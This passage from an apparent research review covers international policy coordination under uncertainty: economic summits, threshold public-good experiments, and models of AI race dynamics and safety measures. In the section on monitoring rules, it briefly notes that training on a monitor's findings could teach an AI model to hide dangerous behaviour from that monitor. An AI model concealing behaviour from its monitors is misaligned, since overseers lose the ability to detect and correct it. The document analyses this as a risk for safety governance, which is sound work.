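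By late 1986 Japanese and German exporters were complaining that the dollar was too weak. In February 1987 the same five countries and Canada met at the Louvre in Paris and agreed to hold the dollar "around current levels". Japan would increase public spending, while Germany and the others would cut taxes. The United States bought dollars heavily, as agreed, but the dollar kept falling for much of 1987 and did not stabilise until 1988.

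Hefeker and Neugart write that both Germany and Japan came to regret these agreements. In Japan's case, the criticism is that the loose money and public spending it contributed fed a bubble, whose collapse led to a decade of stagnation. Eichengreen doubts this. He blames the bubble mainly on the growth of Japan's securities markets, which let large companies borrow there instead of from banks. The banks then turned to property lending, and regulators did not stop them. He attributes the stagnation to the authorities' failure to prevent first a banking crisis and then deflation.

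Critics had made a similar charge about an earlier agreement. In 1927 senior central bankers from the United States, Britain, France and Germany met secretly on Long Island to relieve pressure on the pound. The Federal Reserve cut its discount rate and made $80 million of open-market purchases. Some historians think this fuelled the boom that ended in the crash, while Eichengreen again places more blame on weak regulation and reckless lending. In both cases a central bank loosened policy partly for another country's benefit and a bubble followed, but this sequence alone doesn't show that the agreement caused the bubble.

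### London, 2009

During the 2008–09 financial crisis, demand fell in many countries at once, and each government had a reason to let the others spend first. At the London summit in April 2009, leaders of the G20, a group of large advanced and emerging economies, backed a joint stimulus meant to prevent this free-riding. Blanchard and colleagues write in a VoxEU column that economists generally think the stimulus raised global welfare. They add that governments may find it less embarrassing to run up debt when everyone else is doing it too.

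It is less clear how much of this stimulus was due to coordination. The G20 called it "the largest coordinated fiscal stimulus in history", but *The Economic and Political Case for Coordinating Fiscal Stimulus* (2018) raises the possibility that countries would have done the same anyway. Under Frankel's strict definition, only spending that governments would not have undertaken alone counts as coordination. The welfare gain from the whole stimulus may therefore be much larger than the gain from the agreement.

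The London summit came closer to a common policy than the Bonn summit had. A common policy may be easier to agree on, but Eichengreen points out that the world would have received the same boost with fewer debt problems afterwards if countries with sound finances had spent more and heavily indebted ones less.

The agreement soon faded. At the Seoul summit in November 2010, the G20 could not agree on which changes in monetary and fiscal policy would benefit everyone. The United States had suggested limits of 4 percent on current account surpluses and deficits, but the others did not accept them. During the euro crisis, some European governments accused Germany of making matters worse by restricting spending, while Germany and its allies blamed loose budgets.

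### The path without the agreement

Nobody has seen what the dollar would have done without the Plaza Accord, or how deep the slump would have been without the London summit. Comparing years with agreements to years without them would partly measure the difference between crises and ordinary years because, as Blanchard and colleagues observe, governments tend to coordinate in turbulent times.

Regret is also a poor measure of harm. Germans could compare the inflation they got with the inflation they had hoped for, but to judge the Bonn agreement they needed to know what inflation would have been without it. Parties that share an error can also call a harmful agreement a success.

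An economic model can estimate what would have happened without an agreement, but any conclusion about the agreement's effects then depends on the model. In the Brookings comparison, which took place between the Plaza and Louvre accords, models disagreed even about whether monetary spillovers were positive or negative. The cases are therefore better evidence of why governments signed the agreements than of what they gained from them.

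### Consensus or uncertainty

Eichengreen thinks that governments agree most easily on technical questions, which they can leave to experts with similar training and beliefs. Permanent institutions, good political relations and an existing system that everyone wants to preserve also help, he adds. In 1867 delegates from twenty states, most of whom shared a faith in free markets and standard measures, met in Paris and agreed to move toward the gold standard. Conferences in 1878, 1881 and 1892 achieved nothing of substance because the delegates disagreed about gold and silver. Even the 1867 agreement was not binding, and countries later adopted gold largely for their own reasons.

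Hefeker and Neugart offer another explanation for London. In their theory, governments can cooperate without agreeing on a model if they are uncertain enough about spillovers. Governments with different views may therefore have cooperated in 2009 because they were unusually unsure how they would affect one another. As the uncertainty receded, the old differences mattered again. Meyer and colleagues report a similar argument from Ghosh and Masson, who think coordination is episodic because the crises that create large uncertainties are rare.

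The uncertainty explanation does not easily account for the governments' agreement in London to spend more. Uncertain spillovers are a reason to do less together than alone, and when two governments hold exactly opposite views, the common policy in Hefeker and Neugart's model is to do nothing. The theory is consistent with the London agreement if the governments were also very unsure how well stimulus would work at home, or if their views were much closer than in that extreme case.

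A crisis changes the level of uncertainty, but it also makes spillovers larger and easier to see, and many governments face the same problem. Hefeker and Neugart themselves mention that awareness of strong spillovers may have helped in 2009, and that the G20 made early progress on financial regulation, where experts disagreed less.

The table compares the main cases with both explanations. The entries are rough judgements based on the histories above, except for one added case, the 1933 London conference, where governments discussed a joint response to the Depression but failed to agree on one.

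| Conference | Did the parties share a model? | Was there an acute crisis? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, 1851 | No | Recurring epidemics | No broad commitment |
| Venice, 1892 | Partly | Recurring epidemics | Convention on cholera |
| London, 1933 | No | Yes | Failure |
| Bonn, 1978 | No | No | Tailored package |
| Plaza, 1985 | On the dollar | No | Joint sales of dollars |
| London, 2009 | On the need for stimulus | Yes | Joint stimulus |
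| Seoul, 2010 | No | Receding | No agreement on policy changes |

Consensus fits these cases better than crisis does. The failure in 1933 is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty explanation, although the conference also faced a trade war, the Nazi government in Germany and the collapse of the monetary system it might have saved. Bonn fits neither explanation well and looks more like an exchange of concessions between governments that disagreed.

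The consensus explanation may seem to fit the record partly because historians know which conferences succeeded and may find more common ground among the delegates who signed. A better test would use forecasts each government recorded before the talks, with its central estimate of a spillover and the range it considered plausible. If consensus matters, agreements should come when the central estimates converge, whereas if uncertainty matters, they should come when the ranges widen, even if the central estimates stay far apart. The same records could show whether agreement faded after 2009 because views moved apart or because governments became more certain of the views they already had.

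### The honest broker

Jonathan Ostry and Atish Ghosh (2016) think that uncertainty usually makes agreement harder, because it lets each side interpret spillovers in its own favour. One country can claim that its policy helps the rest of the world while another claims to be harmed by it. After the financial crisis, countries that loosened monetary policy had this argument with countries whose currencies rose as a result. In *On the obstacles to international policy coordination*, Ostry and Ghosh count such disagreement among the main reasons coordination is rare, along with differences in country size and governments' failure to recognise trade-offs among their own goals. They expect the gains from overcoming these obstacles to be modest, about the size of the estimated gains from freeing world trade.

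In the IMF's *Obstacles to International Policy Coordination and How to Overcome Them* (2013), Ostry and Ghosh propose that countries first state openly how they think their policies affect others. An "honest broker" would then scrutinise these claims, since each country is likely to be biased. Governments could use the results to exchange policy changes that benefit both sides. Policies that worsen global imbalances or threaten financial stability abroad would receive special scrutiny. Where coordination is impossible, Ostry and Ghosh would rely on general rules to limit the harm countries do to one another.

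Outside experts have sometimes turned delicate political disputes into technical questions. In 1950 West Germany ran a trade deficit within the European Payments Union, through which European countries settled their accounts. The union sent two economists, Alec Cairncross and Per Jacobsson, who concluded that Germany was mainly short of cash. Eichengreen credits their report with making the dispute a technical one, and the union gave Germany a loan.

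The IMF had less success with a broader question in 2006 and 2007, when it brought together the United States, the euro area, China, Japan and Saudi Arabia to discuss global trade imbalances. The United States acknowledged that it should reduce its deficit, and China acknowledged that it should improve its exchange rate system, but both then continued as before. Eichengreen thinks the IMF is reluctant to criticise the large countries on which it depends, and that these countries seldom follow its advice anyway.

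Hefeker and Neugart object that a broker also has its own model. Critics of the IMF complain that many of its staff trained at American universities and share an American view of the economy. Others accuse it of prescribing the same policies to countries with different needs. If a powerful broker imposes its model, governments that disagree may prefer no agreement.

Even an impartial broker can be wrong. Before 2007 the IMF and the G20 worried mostly that foreign investors would suddenly abandon the dollar, but a different crisis came. If the IMF had persuaded every government to prepare for a run on the dollar, governments that had disagreed would all have made the same mistake. Governments could reduce this risk by asking a broker to publish forecasts from several models and later compare them with what happened.

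## Laboratory experiments on cooperation under uncertainty

In the laboratory, economists can give groups of people the same decision with more or less information and compare what they do, which is impossible with a historical event such as the Bonn summit. They often use the threshold public-good game. Each player gets some money and decides how much to contribute to a common project. If total contributions fall short of a threshold, every player suffers a loss, including those who contributed. Much of the recent work is motivated by climate change, with contributions representing cuts in emissions and the loss representing a catastrophe such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

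### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran the game with groups of ten. Each player had €11 to spend on up to 20 chips, with the first ten costing €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15.

Without the threshold, this would be an ordinary free-riding problem. A cheap chip costs €0.10 and brings the group €0.50, but the buyer gets only €0.05 of that. Players who care only about their own money would buy nothing, although all of them would be better off if everyone bought ten cheap chips.

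Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150. If each player buys 15 chips, each ends up with €12.50. A player who buys one chip fewer saves €1 but triggers the €15 loss, so nobody wants to cut back while the others do their share. But if the others buy nothing, a single player can't reach 150 and does best to buy nothing too, and everyone loses €4. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, and all the players prefer the one that reaches the threshold, so they only need to trust one another to aim for it.

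If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment. The chip is worth €2 to the whole group, so the players would do best to buy all 200 chips. But a player who pays €1 for an expensive chip gets back only €0.20. Anyone who skips all ten expensive chips while the other nine players buy theirs ends up €8 better off than if they had bought them. Players again gain by free-riding, and in the only equilibrium nobody buys anything. Barrett developed the theory behind this result in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*.

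Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect, because the players still know exactly when a missing chip will cause one. If the threshold is 150 and the loss may be anywhere from €10 to €20, a player who withholds a chip needed to reach the threshold saves €1 and loses at least €10.

### The 2012 experiment

Barrett and Dannenberg tested these predictions on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, with ten groups in each of four treatments. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw these proposals and pledges, which were not binding. A computerised spinning wheel then determined any values the players did not know.

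| What the players did not know | Average proposal for the group | Average pledge per player | Average group total | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 149.1 | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold (100 to 200) | 166.3 | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167.0 | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold asked more of one another but bought about half as many chips. Only four of these twenty groups had any chance of avoiding the loss, and the highest chance was 20 percent. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, whether or not the players knew the threshold.

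Players also used pledges differently when they did not know the threshold. When they knew it, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, though in each of the two groups that failed, one player bought far fewer. When only the threshold was unknown, 82 percent bought fewer than they had pledged. In a questionnaire, players described their proposals as a way to get others to contribute. Many proposed less than 200, the best total for the group, because they thought a lower figure was more believable.

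The theory's one error was to predict that nobody would contribute if the threshold was unknown. The most common contribution was ten chips, which was all of a player's cheap chips. Many players were willing to help the group when it cost them only €1.

### How narrow the range must be

An expensive chip is worth buying for one's own sake if the reduction in risk and the €0.05 payment are together worth at least its price of €1. If the range of possible thresholds is $R$ chips wide, each chip within it lowers the chance of the €15 loss by $1/R$, so the condition is

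$$\frac{15}{R} + 0.05 \geq 1$$

This holds for ranges up to about 15.8 chips wide. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this dividing line with three new ranges. The first and last rows of the table come from the 2012 experiment.

| Possible thresholds | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Total needed to be safe | Average group total | Players who bought at least what they pledged | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
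|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 150 | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 155 | 153.5 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 160 | 117.4 | 55% | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 165 | 112.9 | 46% | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 200 | 77.2 | 18% | 0 of 10 |

Widening the range by five chips at each end, from 145–155 to 140–160, cut the average total by 36 chips. The six groups in the second row that were not certain to avoid the loss still had a chance of avoiding it, but no group in the third row reached even the lowest possible threshold. The highest total in the third row was 139, one chip short, so none of that group's expensive chips reduced its risk of the loss.

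The drop between the second and third rows is strong evidence for the dividing line, since the two treatments differ so little. However, contributions stayed well above zero beyond the line and were significantly lower in the widest range than in the two intermediate ones, so behaviour did not simply switch from full cooperation to none.

The widest range in which cooperation survives also depends on the payoffs. If each player stood to lose €60 instead of €15, cooperation should survive in ranges up to about 63 chips wide. The experiment therefore does not show how precisely scientists must locate a real threshold.

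### Ranges without probabilities

The players in these games knew the odds. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) withheld the odds from some groups, a situation economists call *ambiguity*. They put 300 students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, players contributed €0, €2 or €4 and then saw what the others had contributed. If a group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost 90 percent of their remaining money.

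Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. For the other forty, it could be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240, and a ball drawn at the end determined which. Ten of these groups knew that all the values were equally likely, and another ten knew that values near €120 were more likely. For the remaining twenty, neither the participants nor the researchers knew the odds in advance. In ten of these groups, each participant had secretly chosen an extra ball to add to the draw. For the other ten, a student in another room had distributed 50 balls among the values without knowing what they were for.

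All ten groups that knew the threshold reached €120, compared with four of the twenty that knew only the odds and one of the twenty that did not know the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) again reports that groups always succeed when they know the threshold and that uncertainty generally harms cooperation.

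Counting the groups that reached €120 somewhat overstates the harm done by uncertainty, because a group that made the best choice would count as a failure. When all 13 thresholds are equally likely, a group does best to contribute €100, which is enough 46 percent of the time. Contributing more would improve those odds but leave the members too little money to make it worthwhile.

Free-riding was tempting in this game as well. If all the values are equally likely and each player plans to contribute €20, each can expect to keep €11.70. A player who contributed nothing while the other five stuck to the plan could expect €20.60. A selfish player might still contribute, mainly for fear that the others would respond to free-riding by contributing less.

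The players did respond in this way. The group with the lowest total contributed only €6 in the first round and €26 overall, while the best group in the same treatment contributed €14 in the first round and €118 overall. Groups that started low tended to stay low, both under ambiguity and when all the values were equally likely. Groups that shared the burden unevenly also contributed less. About 31 percent of all players said they had cut their contributions after seeing others contribute little.

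It is less clear how much harm came from not knowing the odds. The difference between four successes in twenty and one in twenty is weak evidence by itself. Groups that knew values near €120 were more likely contributed significantly more than the ambiguity groups, but they also had a better idea of where the threshold was, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of missing probabilities.

### Replications and early warnings

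The closest replication did not find the effect reported in 2012. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, ran a very similar game with 580 students in Vienna. When the group's total contributions had to reach the threshold, making the threshold uncertain, between 100 and 200, did not significantly lower contributions or the chance of success.

The Vienna students mostly kept their pledges, unlike those in Magdeburg. The Magdeburg students had also played five practice rounds, in which they could see how others behaved, while the Vienna students had played none. Carlsson and colleagues doubt that such a small difference should matter so much, but they point out that if it does, the earlier results depend heavily on how researchers run the experiment.

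The Vienna players also paid only €0.50 for an expensive chip. A player who bought one in the widest range got back €0.20, so the theory again predicts free-riding. But a player gained just €0.30 by not buying the chip, instead of €0.80, which may have made pledges easier to keep.

Carlsson and colleagues also tried a *weakest-link* version, in which the group avoids the loss only if every player reaches the threshold. Protection against contagious disease can work like this when one careless country can expose all the others. Groups usually succeeded when they knew that each player had to buy 15 chips, but almost always failed when the number could be anything from 10 to 20.

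Free-riding does not explain this failure, because nobody gains by cutting back alone. If all ten players buy 20 chips, one who buys 19 instead saves €0.50 but raises the chance of the €15 loss by one in eleven, which costs €1.36 on average. But buying 20 chips is a waste if someone else buys only 12, and uncertainty about the threshold makes it harder to guess what the others will do. Cooperation can therefore break down even when every player is willing to buy as many chips as the others. Pledges and proposals improved the chance of success in both versions, especially this one.

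Other experiments have tested what happens when players learn more about the threshold during the game. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) used the ten-round game with 240 people in Australia. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between zero and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups facing uncertainty got an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

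| What the groups knew | Average total | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of $120 | $119.0 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.4 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | $109.4 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | $124.2 | 61% |

The narrower warning raised contributions significantly in the second half of the game. The improvement in the chance of success was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each treatment. Uncertainty was also less harmful than in the 2012 game, where groups that did not know the threshold had almost no chance of success.

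Even after the narrower warning, only two groups in ten contributed the $132 needed to be safe. An extra $2 from each player would have raised a group's total from $120 to $132 and its chance of success from 50 to 100 percent. But the groups stopped almost exactly where a selfish player stops gaining from contributing more, at a total of about $125. Beyond that point, each extra dollar mostly protects other people's money.

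The same team has since run a larger experiment with 750 people in 150 groups. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, found that uncertainty made no significant difference to total contributions when the expected threshold was 100 tokens, half of what the players had, but lowered them when it was 150. By contrast, Dannenberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Suleiman and others in which uncertainty helped when the expected threshold was high and hurt when it was low.

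In the new experiment, some groups expected a threshold of about 100 tokens and learned halfway through that it was closer to 150. After this warning, they contributed more than groups that got none, but not significantly more than groups that had expected an uncertain threshold of about 150 from the start. Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a warning may help groups pass the old threshold without getting them past the new one.

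Together, the experiments show that uncertainty about a threshold can destroy cooperation, but not that it always does. Knowing the threshold helps most reliably when contributing is expensive and each player has little effect on the outcome.

### Deciding whether to join

Players in these games belong to the group from the start, whereas a country can free-ride by staying out of a treaty. Economists including Charles Kolstad, Alistair Ulph, Michael Finus and Pedro Pintassilgo have studied how uncertainty affects the decision to join.

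Ten countries can each make an effort that costs 1 and gives every country a benefit of 0.15. Those that sign a treaty decide together, so they make the effort only if each member's effort benefits the members by at least 1 in total. This takes seven members, since 7 × 0.15 is 1.05. If one leaves, the other six stop, and the country that left loses its gain of 0.05. An eighth country would bear a cost of 1 to gain an extra 0.15, so it stays out. The treaty therefore has seven members, and the ten countries together gain 7 × (1.5 − 1) = 3.5.

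Now suppose that 0.15 is only the average benefit each country expects. The table compares treaties that countries sign before they learn the true benefit with those they sign afterward, and adds a case with a higher average benefit of 0.35. In the last two rows, the two possibilities are equally likely.

| What the countries do not know | Sign first: members | Sign first: expected total gain | Learn first: members | Learn first: expected total gain |
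|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which five get 0.24 and which five get 0.06 | 7 | 3.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Whether all get 0.15 or all get 0.55 | 3 | 7.5 | 7 or 2 | 6.25 |
| Whether all gain 0.45 or all lose 0.15 | 7 | 3.5 | 3 or 0 | 5.25 |

In the first row, ignorance helps because every country thinks it may be one of those that benefit most. Once the countries know their benefits, the five with low benefits refuse to join, since each would get back at most 0.6 for a cost of 1 even if all ten took part. Side payments can solve this, because three of the high-benefit countries could pay all five low-benefit countries to join, which would give the treaty eight members and raise the total gain to 4.

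In the second row, learning does harm for a different reason. Fewer countries make the effort when its benefit is higher. If the benefit turns out to be 0.55, two countries are enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the other eight free-ride. If it is 0.15, seven take part.

Learning helps in the third row because it stops the countries from carrying out a harmful policy together. This gain outweighs the loss from having fewer members when the policy works.

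The advantage of signing first also depends on members staying in after they learn the true benefit. In the first row, a member with a low benefit pays 1 and gets 0.42, so it will leave if it can. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest changing such incentives directly, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. In their game with a threshold between 100 and 200, a penalty above €8 would make it unprofitable to skip the expensive chips when everyone else buys theirs.

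### Where the games differ from real negotiations

Researchers can use these games to learn how uncertainty changes behaviour because they set the payoffs and decide what the players know. In the simulations with rival economic models, governments always carry out their bargain, and the question is whether it makes them better off. In the threshold games, researchers set the payoffs so that cooperation benefits the group, then test whether people cooperate.

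In these games, contributing a chip may turn out to be useless, but it never makes the loss more likely. If a policy may backfire, however, a group that failed to cooperate might be better off than one that succeeded. The players also all receive the same accurate information about the possible thresholds, so the games do not test how people cooperate when they disagree about the right model or all make the same error.

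The players are usually students with equal stakes who know one another only by letters or invented names. Barrett and Dannenberg listed twelve experiments on uncertain thresholds, and eleven of them used students. Professional negotiators can talk for months, revise their offers and build trust, although they also have to answer to people at home. A few large countries may find cooperation easier than ten small players, because each has more effect on the outcome and may bear more of the loss. But when countries differ in size and wealth, they have no obvious equal share to agree on, and Dannenberg and colleagues note that each tends to prefer the idea of fairness that costs it least.

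An experiment closer to the problem of policy with uncertain effects would give players conflicting estimates of what their contributions do and make some contributions harmful. Researchers could then measure how often groups reach an agreement and how often they would have been better off without one.

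## Formal models of AI developers and safety measures

The players in the threshold games knew that a contribution could never make a loss more likely, but AI developers do not know this about their safety measures. The two-party model can describe their situation if $x$ is how much of a measure each developer adopts. The own effect is then the measure's effect on the risk from the developer's own systems, and the spillover is its effect on risk elsewhere, such as from a rival's systems.

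Spillovers between developers often depend on how a rival reacts. A developer that publishes a better safety test helps its rival directly, but if it delays a release, the rival may either delay too or hurry. The spillover $b$ in the two-party model covers only direct effects because it holds the other party's policy fixed. Models of races between developers also include the rival's reaction.

### Four measures

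A joint slowdown gives developers more time for safety research before they train stronger systems. It also means more months with the systems they already have, which carry some danger while people use them. Gan (2026) weighs these two effects in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In a simplified version, suppose the danger still ahead adds up to $H$, a month of safety research lowers it by a fraction $\sigma$, and a month of waiting adds a danger of $h$. Another month of delay helps only if

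$$\sigma H > h$$

With $H = 0.5$ and $h = 0.01$, delay helps if research removes 4 percent of the remaining danger each month, which saves 0.02, but does harm if research removes only 1 percent, which saves 0.005. The sign of the own effect therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

How other developers would react to a slowdown is just as uncertain. In Gan's model, when one of three evenly matched labs slows down a little, the other two also slow down if the prize for commercial leadership is more than three times the value each lab keeps without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. An agreement to slow down together removes this uncertainty about the developers that sign, but not about those that stay out.

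Under a shared capability threshold, developers agree to pause or add safeguards once a system can do certain things, such as help someone build a biological weapon. The size of the benefit is more uncertain than its sign, because nobody knows at what capability level the danger begins. The rule can still do harm if developers assume that everything below the threshold is safe. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that agree to pace themselves. When no firm is ahead, they all develop at full speed until they reach the limit of what safety research can handle, then slow down. Real firms that behaved this way but set the limit too high would pass the true limit at full speed.

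A common training or monitoring rule might require every developer to use a second AI model to monitor its main model for dangerous behaviour. Developers can measure how well this works on current models, but the next ones may respond differently. If developers also use the monitor's findings in training, it is uncertain whether the rule helps or harms, since this could teach a model either to behave well or to hide the behaviour the monitor looks for. The rule also makes developers more alike, so a weakness in the monitor may expose all of them at once.

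Incident sharing means developers tell one another when a safeguard fails. Frankel's strict definition of coordination excludes such exchanges, but they fit the two-party model as a nearly pure spillover. The sender gains little and may lose customers, while the others can repair the same fault. The others benefit more when their systems are similar to the sender's. The spillover can become harmful if the report reaches attackers or shows rivals how advanced the sender is. A repair may also make a dangerous system just safe enough that someone releases it.

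### Where the two-party model does not fit

A government that causes inflation can bring it down again, but an AI catastrophe may be permanent. The parties in the learning example corrected a false belief by watching their losses for several rounds. Developers can't do this if the catastrophe is permanent, because the evidence they need may be the catastrophe. They have to learn from tests and smaller failures instead.

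Permanent losses also make it unclear how to apply Brainard's advice to do less under uncertainty. A developer may be unsure about both a safety measure and the system it is meant to control, so the advice could support using less of the measure or doing less development.

Developers outside an agreement matter more when any one developer can cause a disaster for everyone. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing one. The total risk is then 27.1 percent. If two of them sign an agreement that halves their own risk, the total falls to 18.8 percent. But if the third responds by hurrying and its risk doubles, the total rises to 27.8 percent, slightly higher than it was without the agreement.

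The effects of safety measures also change as AI systems improve. Developers may replace their models before collecting enough evidence to tell how well a measure works, and an estimate from the old models may be inaccurate for the new ones.

### What rivals know about one another

The early race models include uncertainty about competitors but not about safety measures. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model $n$ teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$, using the winner's own safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and $1 - e$ to every other team, where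 $e$ is the *enmity* between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more than losing to an equally careful rival. But it also makes disaster more likely by $\varepsilon$ if it wins, which happens with probability $1/n$. The gain and the cost are equal at

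$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or the teams choose full safety if this is above 1. They take fewer precautions when there are more of them, when they dislike one another more, or when differences in capability matter less. The table gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with $\mu = 1.5$.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
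|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to keep up, and a leader that learns its closest rival is near also cuts them. It is therefore risky for developers to share information that reveals their capabilities, even for safety reasons.

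Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that the result depends on how much luck matters. In their model of two states, the first wins with probability

$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1) + \exp(mk_2)}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the two scores and $m$ is the *decisiveness* of the race. If $m$ is zero, the winner is random, and if it is very high, the state with the better score almost always wins, as in the older model.

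When two equally capable states know each other's capability, each chooses a safety level of $2/(me)$, up to a maximum of 1. With $m = 4$ and $e = 1$, both choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If one state is instead ahead by 1, it chooses full safety, the other chooses 0.32, and the chance of disaster falls to 15 percent. Information about capabilities therefore increases the danger when rivals discover that they are close and reduces it when they discover that they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the reduction is the stronger effect unless the race is highly decisive, so making capabilities public is usually safer than letting each state know only its own. They quote Albert Einstein, who said he would not have supported work on the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

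Uncertainty about the technology can also discourage racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. Under the paper's formula and safety level, a country that races while an equal rival pauses has an 82 percent chance of winning if the uncertainty parameter is 0.1, but only a 57 percent chance if it is 0.5. Racing adds the same danger in both cases, but it improves the chance of winning less when uncertainty is higher.

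Developers that want to stop also need to know whether their rivals have stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that cannot resume development once they stop. If the firms detect each other's stops too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to follow in time. But faster detection can make matters worse when each firm is only moderately sure that the other is rational. Each is then tempted to wait until it sees the other stop, which can prevent both from stopping early unless detection is very fast.

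### When safety work speeds up the race

In all these models, the parties know what their precautions achieve. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, keep that assumption and ask what happens when the technology itself becomes safer. Each of two states has technical knowledge at level 1, 2 or 3 and may reach the next level in each period. A state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Using the powerful version makes the state more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 can win without risk.

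Suppose both states are at level 2. The table uses one of the sets of numbers from Stafford and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.3. The weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 50 percent chance of failing harmlessly. The powerful version has a 5 percent chance of failing harmlessly. Each state has a 25 percent chance of reaching level 3 after each period. The table is based on their assumption that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available.

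| Chance that one use of the powerful version causes disaster | Version both states use | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Weaker | 8.7% |
| 20% | Powerful | 21.0% |
| 15% | Powerful | 15.8% |
| 8% | Powerful | 8.4% |

Reducing the powerful version's risk slightly, from 22 to 20 percent, more than doubles the total risk because both states then choose to use that version. Safety research has to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8 percent before the total risk falls back to its original level. If the enmity is 0.6, the states already use the powerful version at any risk below about 34 percent, so every improvement in the table lowers the total risk. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety advances until they have larger ones, or work on making a less powerful version safer.

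They also find that a state that has fallen behind may be more dangerous than one level with its rival. If it badly wants to avoid losing and its less advanced technology has a fair chance of working, it may take a risk that it would avoid if it caught up. *The IAEA Solution* examines a tailored package for such cases, in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, neither state has a reason to break the pact.

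Gan's labs also respond to better safety research by racing, but this cancels only part of the safety benefit. The model follows three labs from the point where AI can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human experts. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Each lab bears the full commercial cost of its own delay but counts only a third of the reduction in danger, and it also risks losing the prize to a rival. With Gan's numbers, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the total accumulated hazard by at least 0.083, while labs that choose a common speed accept it if the reduction is at least 0.0025.

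In this scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk to 63 percent if the labs kept the same speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66 percent. Requiring every lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent lowers the risk to 53.6 percent, even though the labs race faster. A common rule on speed, with no change in the share devoted to safety, extends the race to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6 percent. These figures depend on illustrative judgements about how dangerous AI is, many of them from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The comparison between measures is therefore more informative than the risk levels themselves.

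The two models differ partly because states in Stafford and colleagues' model choose among a few versions of a technology, while labs in Gan's model adjust their speed gradually. A small improvement can therefore cause a large jump in risk-taking in the first model. That model seems closer to a decision about whether to release a system, and Gan's to a decision about how much computing power to use in developing one.

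Safety progress can also make restraint easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms choose speeds between 0 and 1, while the capability that safety research can handle rises at a speed $g$ below 1. If either firm goes beyond it, disaster threatens both at a rate $\lambda$. A firm's own development raises its profit at a rate $\alpha$, and its rival's development lowers it at a rate $\beta$. When $\lambda$ is constant, the firms can keep to the safe speed only if

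$$\lambda \geq (1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$$

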